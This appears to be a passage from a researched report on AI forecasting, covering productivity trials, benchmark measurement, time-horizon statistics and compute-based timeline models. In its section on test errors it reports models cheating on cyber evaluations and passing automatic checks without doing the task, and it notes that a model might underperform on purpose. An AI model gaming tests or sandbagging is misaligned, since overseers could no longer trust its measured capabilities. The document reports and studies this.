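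The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who had detailed information about the design and the projects, to predict the result. On average, the economists expected a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, every group's average forecast was far too optimistic.

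The experts had some basis for optimism, since earlier experiments on set coding exercises had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and a guess of 38% is about halfway between. But those exercises were small and self-contained, whereas these developers worked on old projects that averaged over a million lines of code and where much of the important knowledge was undocumented. The experts seem to have made little allowance for this difference, and they had only a modest financial incentive to do so. Most could earn no more than $50 for accuracy, and someone who predicted a 38% time saving would still have received about $20 under the payment formula.

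After finishing, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, even though the measured slowdown came from times they had reported themselves for each task. Using AI for months had barely changed their view of it. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, novices who had AI became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The novices could easily tell when an experiment had failed, but the developers could not see how long a task would have taken without AI.

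The developers' forecasts still contained useful information. Their predicted times correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and on other tasks the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. They could tell which tasks suited AI but overestimated the average saving, so much of their error was directional bias rather than random error.

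Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these projects to all programming. They found some evidence that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and neither factor would apply to someone starting a new project.

### Why the newer estimates are less clear

In August 2025 the researchers began a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point towards a saving:

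| Estimate | Change in time with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

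Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

If AI would save a developer 10% of the time on seven tasks and 60% on three others of the same length, the average saving is 25%. If the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%, even if the researchers randomise the other seven carefully. Some developers also worked on something else while waiting for an AI agent to finish, which made their time on each task hard to record.

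These problems affect how the original forecasts are scored. The developers had predicted a 24% saving for early 2025, and the interval for returning developers includes that figure. Their forecast may therefore have been less than a year too early, although the interval for new developers excludes a 24% saving.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they rely on people's own estimates, which the trials were meant to check. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On questions about the value of the work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people spend time on things that AI makes easy, such as an interactive chart of their data that they wouldn't have built by hand.

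The respondents also forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. There is reason to discount all of these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, most of whom presumably knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

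A newer design compares two models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone the same task, making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fixing the task also stops participants from choosing what to submit. But this design measures only the gain from one model to another, so it can't test forecasts of how much AI helps compared with no AI.

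### Are test scores forecast too low and usefulness too high?

Biosecurity experts expected AI to match top virologists on a written test about five years later than it did. A similar panel then greatly overestimated how much AI would help people in the 2025 laboratory trial. The obvious explanation is that experts underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness.

AI models can help less at work than their test scores suggest. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity more than software output, because colleagues spent longer reviewing the code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes another study, in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't rise as much. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2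 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Someone who extrapolated from test scores could therefore expect too much, but these studies didn't collect forecasts, so they don't show that forecasters did this.

Forecasters may also expect too much of interventions in general, not only those involving AI. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, though the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) cites an experiment in which forecasters were too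 optimistic about a trial even when they knew that a pilot had found no effect. Those who called themselves experts were especially slow to adjust to the pilot's result. The forecasts for both AI trials fit this pattern of overoptimism, which could explain much of their error without any special misunderstanding of AI.

Other evidence indicates that forecasters do not always expect too much of AI in practice. The forecasters in AI Digest's survey expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they actually earned. Revenue is a loose measure of usefulness, since the developers who believed AI had saved them time might well have paid for tools that slowed them down. Still, revenue probably would not have grown so much faster than expected if forecasters had generally overrated what AI could do for customers.

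A trial of job interviews is stronger evidence, because it measured results. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. According to Chicago Booth, most of the firm's recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse than people, or only as well, at recommending, engaging and retaining staff. But according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. The recruiters had an obvious reason to doubt that software could do their job, so their pessimism may not be typical of forecasters.

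METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was higher than its team had expected, which supports the same conclusion. The estimate did not come from a randomised trial, so it should count for less than the hiring result.

Forecasters may overrate AI as an assistant and underrate it when it does a whole job itself, which would reconcile these cases. The novices had to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and then carry out the work by hand, and the programmers had to check and repair code that they could often have written faster themselves. The voice agent conducted the whole interview. But this explanation comes from the same few results it is meant to explain, and the hiring trial differs from the other two in many ways, including who made the forecasts. A fairer test would be to ask one panel to predict both how much AI helps people with a task and how well it does the same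 task alone.

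## How well tests measure what a model can do

An accurate forecast can look wrong if the test result used to score it is inaccurate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from about 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, although the model had not changed. METR had added tasks, corrected or removed faulty ones, and moved to new testing software. If the doubling time is unchanged, the revision reduces GPT-5's lag behind the fast progress that Ryan Greenblatt had thought possible for August 2025 from about eight months to about five.

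### Getting more out of the same model

A score measures how well a model performed with particular instructions, tools and computing time. If the test is sound, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because more effort to draw out its best performance (better elicitation) might have raised it.

A model's test score may rise with each step the tester takes to help it, without anyone training a new model from scratch. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. Given only that request, the model writes one fix without knowing whether it works. A better prompt tells it to find the cause first and to consider unusual inputs. The tester can add tools that let the model run the program and read the error messages. This takes a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. More computation at run time lets the model keep trying after several fixes have failed,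 or lets the tester collect several attempts and choose the best. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of successful repairs.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training computation would have improved a model as much as techniques applied after training. Matching the improvement would have taken more than five times the training computation for most of the techniques they reviewed, and more than twenty times for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from models that are now long out of date.

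Computation at run time has become more important since then, because newer models make better use of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by varying how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model could use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. Even larger budgets may be too small for some tests. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance on simulated company networks was still improving at 100 million tokens.

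Small token budgets distort test results most on long tasks. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a strong model's time horizon. Extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

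The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, time horizons on AISI's hacking tasks doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. At the slower pace, going from a 2-hour time horizon to a 14-hour one takes six to eight months. Two reviewers who used different budgets could therefore date the same threshold half a year apart.

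Changing the scaffold made less difference in METR's tests. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently, and both did better with the old software, so the other changes may be noise.

### Errors in the tests

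A test score is not a lower bound on a model's ability if the model can earn points without having that ability. Some models pass the automatic check without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR has people review suspicious runs, and rescore them if necessary, before it publishes a time horizon.

Leaked test items can also raise scores, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Comparing results on public and private tasks is one way to check for this. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Leakage probably doesn't explain this drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple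 checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 generally does well on.

Testers sometimes make a test easier by accident. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error had given the model more access at the start than AISI intended. The model therefore passed an easier test than AISI meant to set, though AISI's forecast may well have been too cautious anyway.

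Flawed questions can make scores too low or too high. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. Sixteen had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A model that got all the physics right would score about 84% on the 99 questions, while one that had memorised the answer key would score 100%.

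Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular fix can reject other correct fixes. AI Digest's survey included SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of its problems are flawed. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so by that estimate flawed problems could account for at most about half of the remaining 19 points.

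Automatic grading can also accept work that people would reject. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the code passes a set of tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

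The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some were just badly written, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The gap also seemed to widen over time, but the evidence is weak because the trend is not significant among models that were the best available when released.

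METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better prompting might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' judgments don't affect forecasts of the SWE-bench score itself, but a forecast of when AI would resolve 60% of real bug reports could match the benchmark results and still be too early by the maintainers' standards.

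### From a success curve to a time horizon

METR gives each task a length, based on how long skilled people take or are likely to take. A model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Its formula is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. The 50% time horizon is simply h. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives

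80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon h was about 12 hours. METR's results imply an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The table compares this curve with a steeper one that has the same h.

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
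| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

On the steeper curve, the 80% time horizon is 3 hours instead of 70 minutes.

Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's time horizons as though it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% time horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve predicts a higher chance of success on very long tasks.

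### Why the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which simulates testing the model on many different sets of tasks. METR repeatedly draws tasks at random from the real set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the curve each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons. For Opus 4.6, that interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

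The interval is wide mainly because of the shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. If a random draw leaves out some of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve can stay above 50% well past 30 hours, because few of the remaining results pull it down. If the draw leaves out long tasks that it passed, the estimate falls, but results on the many shorter tasks limit how far. The upper end of the interval is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it.

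These limits greatly affect how a forecast date is scored. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 5.3 hours, AI was still about five months away from reaching 12 hours. If it was 66 hours, AI had passed 12 hours almost 11 months earlier.

The interval also leaves out several kinds of error. Most of METR's alternative calculations give a lower 50% time horizon:

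| Change to the calculation | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different kind of curve | Up to about 35% lower |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 25% to 40% lower |

The last correction is the least certain. People have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. METR finds that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest estimates, which makes a model that solves them look more capable than it is.

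In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) argues that the long-run trend is more reliable than any single model's estimate, because time horizons have grown so much that a twofold error hardly changes the slope. A forecast of the trend is therefore easier to score than a forecast of when a model will first reach 12 hours.

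### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The required success rate can also shift the date a model reaches a threshold by more than a year. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. If both horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the 80% horizon will take more than 14 months to reach 12 hours.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines reliability on much easier material, using a Google test of 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. If the threshold were 95%, all five models would be above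 it on the first measure and below it on the second.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is weaker evidence about reliability with text.

Consistency can improve quickly even when the range of problems a model can solve hardly grows. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker and a stronger model on finding the causes of software failures, with three attempts at each case. The stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once. But the share solved on only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved all three times rose by at least 26 points. A forecaster would have seen little progress in what AI can do at all but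 a lot in what it does dependably. A single run can also mislead, since one agent using the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three passes.

The right measure depends on why the threshold matters. A hacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice retries often help less than this, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third.

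High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires dependable performance, because the machine must do tasks better than human workers. Human workers also make mistakes, so a fair threshold would hold people and machines to the same standard. Very high success rates are hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%.

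### Better measurements

Testers can make results comparable by giving every model the same elicitation budget (limits on tokens, tools and attempts). But a budget that was ample for last year's models may be too small for this year's. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results over a range of budgets and describing the test procedure. A score that has stopped rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a model's limit than one that is still rising, although the test procedure may be what prevents further improvement. Forecasting questions could cover the score at one fixed budget, to follow the trend, and separately the best score at any budget.

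Developers can roughly check whether a test understates a model's ability by fine-tuning a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the score barely changes, the original prompts probably missed little. If it jumps after a few examples, the model probably already had the ability. The new score isn't a strict upper bound, because better training might raise it further, while long training may teach the copy something the original could not do. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make its measured ability too low.

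Reporting an interval helps only if the question's rules specify how to use it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is above an eight-hour threshold, but the lower end of the interval was not. A rule based on the central estimate would have settled the question in February 2026, while a rule requiring the whole interval to be above eight hours would have left it open. Either rule is defensible, but forecasters need to know which applies before they answer.

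Companies can also leave a safety margin for later improvements in elicitation. AISI's larger token budget increased the leading time horizon about sevenfold. A company that wanted safeguards in place before a model could do 14-hour hacking tasks might therefore act when a low-budget test showed a time horizon of 2 hours. Companies have to guess the size of the margin because nobody knows how much future tools will add.

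## Models that estimate the threshold itself, and how their answers have moved

A forecaster can calculate a date instead of asking experts for one. The forecaster estimates how much of some input, such as computing power, an AI needs to reach the threshold, and then works out when developers will have that much. The resulting date is as hard to check as any other forecast of a general threshold, but the assumptions about how fast the input will grow are much easier to check, because within a few years anyone can compare them with what happened.

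### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's, from a 2020 draft report. It forecasts "transformative AI", which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future. Cotra treated computation as a key bottleneck and used it as a proxy for progress, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. She measured it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

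Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. Some assume an AI with about the computing power of a human brain, and differ in whether it must learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. Longer planning requires more computation to train, because the AI has to work for longer before it gets feedback. Another guess is the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra counted only nematodes for this figure and treated the contribution of other animals as negligible. Cotra then weighted the guesses, reserving 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

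The model then estimates the supply of computation from trends in how much developers spend on training, how many operations a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. These trends determine the growth of "effective compute", which is physical computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. If effective compute in some year is enough to meet 30% of the guesses, by weight, the model gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by that year. It gave a 50% chance by the early 2050s.

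Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of Cotra's model has held up but that effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed. It relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's extended version against Epoch AI's data. The assumed growth in physical computation below is the assumed total growth divided by the assumed growth from algorithms.

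| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had the least research behind it. The main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built.

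This adjustment explains less than a third of the error in algorithms, since 1.7x is still far below 3.0x. The rest came from using AlexNet as a proxy. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the obvious gains.

Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043 when it uses Epoch AI's growth figures. This is good evidence that the original date was later than the model's logic supported. The 2030 date could still be wrong, because the model's requirement for AGI is still a guess and there is no AGI yet to test it against.

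### How errors in the inputs become errors in years

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the wait is

years = log₁₀(requirement ÷ current supply) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

When only the requirement is wrong, the error in the date is

delay = log₁₀(estimated requirement ÷ true requirement) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes two years to grow 100-fold. Misjudging the compute requirement by a factor of 100 therefore shifts the forecast date by two years, later if the estimate is too high and earlier if it is too low.

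| Requirement too high by a factor of | Delay at 3.6x a year | Delay at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 years | 6 years |

Errors that sound absurd therefore shift the model's dates by only a few years, which is why the nematode error had so little effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dates barely change when the model keeps only the most plausible guess, a human brain that plans over hours to days.

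An error in the growth rate does far more damage, because it applies to the whole distance. Astral Codex Ten puts that distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 21.6 years at 3.6x a year and 11.7 years at 10.7x, so the slower rate makes the date ten years late even if the requirement is exactly right. To cause the same delay at the faster rate, a forecaster would have to set the requirement about 16 billion times too high. (Cotra's median is later than this simple division gives, since the model used a whole range of requirements.)

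Critics noticed parts of this problem at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the final forecast was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for inputs that needed ranges, such as algorithmic progress. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

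Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that if existing methods would reach the threshold only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then. No such new method has replaced deep learning, but his argument is a good reason to expect models of this kind to give dates that are too late. They estimate when one route will reach the threshold, and any other route can only make the actual date earlier. Leaving an obstacle out of the model would instead make its date too early.

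### What forecasters expected of spending and algorithms

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI training, and like Cotra, they expected slow growth. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put these forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that estimates the computation requirement from scaling laws (the measured relationship between computation and performance) instead of biology.

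| | Epoch AI's default inputs | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 6.4% to 11% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6x to 4.5x | 1.4x to 1.7x | 1.2x to 1.6x |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | | 16% | 3.75% |

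Spending made the largest difference to the dates. Spending doubles in 6.6 years if it grows 11% a year, and in 2.4 years if it grows 34%. Some participants thought training costs had levelled off, and others expected tighter budgets or a shortage of training data. One suggested that the recent spending might have been researchers showing off, and that companies would soon become more sensible about it.

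The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. Their growth rates for spending are averages up to 2050, and no one could expect the top of Epoch AI's range to last that long. Starting from $60 million, growth of 91% a year for 26 years would produce a training run costing more than ten times the world's annual output. The question about algorithms also measured progress against AlexNet, the proxy that had misled Cotra, so even accurate forecasts of that measure might have been a poor guide to algorithms at the frontier. Even so, the 3.0x that Crox took from Epoch AI is far above both groups' ranges.

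With superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they said 3.75%. They may never have worked out what their inputs implied, or they may have rejected the model. The direct question defined transformative AI by a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, and someone could easily believe that the computation will be available but doubt that the economy will grow that fast.

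### When outsiders overestimate the computation

Forecasters also need to know how much computation it took to train today's models, which AI companies usually keep secret. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used to train Claude. According to the article, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Willison (2025) reproduces an earlier correction in which Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

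The effect of overestimating training computation depends on where the forecast's computation requirement came from. If it came from biology, a forecaster who thinks current models used three times as much computation as they did will place the threshold about half a year too early (log₁₀ 3 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 0.46). If it came from the same public estimates, the errors can cancel. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and finds that ten times the computation goes with about five times the task length. If every estimate is three times too high, that relationship stays the same, and the requirement is overstated by as much as the computation of current models. But if the estimates are more inflated for newer models, the true relationship is steeper and the requirement is lower.

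Overestimating computation also leads people to attribute some algorithmic progress to hardware. Their estimate of total growth in effective compute may still be right, because they infer algorithmic efficiency from a model's performance relative to the computation it used. But the error changes the forecast for later years, because money, chips and electricity limit hardware growth, while McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research.

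Better algorithms cause a more serious problem for laws that define dangerous models by training computation. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3.0x a year, developers can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later, so a fixed legal threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for. McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

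A model's total training computation also doesn't show what kind of training it received. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% as much computation as pretraining GPT-4o, but improved performance far more per operation.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any such training, has the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the figures behind this judgment. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore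 have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

### The AI Futures Model

The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's newer model is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon required to reach this milestone. The model calculates how much effective compute would produce that horizon, then simulates the growth of compute and research, including the help AI gives researchers.

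In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5 and, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one.

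A simple calculation separates the two changes. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.3 | 68 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.3 | 49 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.7 | 43 months |

As with Cotra's model, the growth rate matters more than the requirement. The faster doubling brings the forecast forward by 19 months, while the lower requirement brings it forward by only six. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than this in total. The full model gives earlier dates than the table because it lets progress accelerate.

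The required horizon is still hard to choose because an AI's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected them to be four times longer. The estimated horizons are two or three times shorter on a random selection of AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

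Naam thinks the gap on real work is much larger and is widening every month. If horizons double every four months, a threefold gap delays a threshold by about six months, and a 33-fold gap, the size Naam's figures for OpenAI imply, delays it by about 20. Those delays would be the same however distant the threshold is. But if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI between June and October, more distant thresholds are delayed longer. The AI Futures Project has since added coding speed-ups and company revenue as alternative ways to set the requirement.

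In November 2026 METR's report on Anthropic exposed an error in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR's figure is right, it favours a rival forecaster who was certain of such a speed-up over the model by at least 25 to 1. But METR's range for the overall speed-up started at 1.3, so the evidence is weaker than that.

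All of the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. Several methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |
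| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is less impressive than it looks because all four methods rely on evidence from one company. The first date moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May, because matching both figures requires slower growth than is typical of simulations that match only the November figure.

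### What a revision can reveal before the event

Repeated revisions can show bias even if the threshold hasn't arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some threshold by 2040 and is certain that next year's models will raise this to 60%. The forecaster should say 60% now. A rational forecaster's probability may move a great deal, but nobody with the same information should be able to predict the average direction:

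average of next year's possible probabilities = this year's probability

If a forecaster's probabilities for fixed dates rise year after year, the earlier ones were probably too low.

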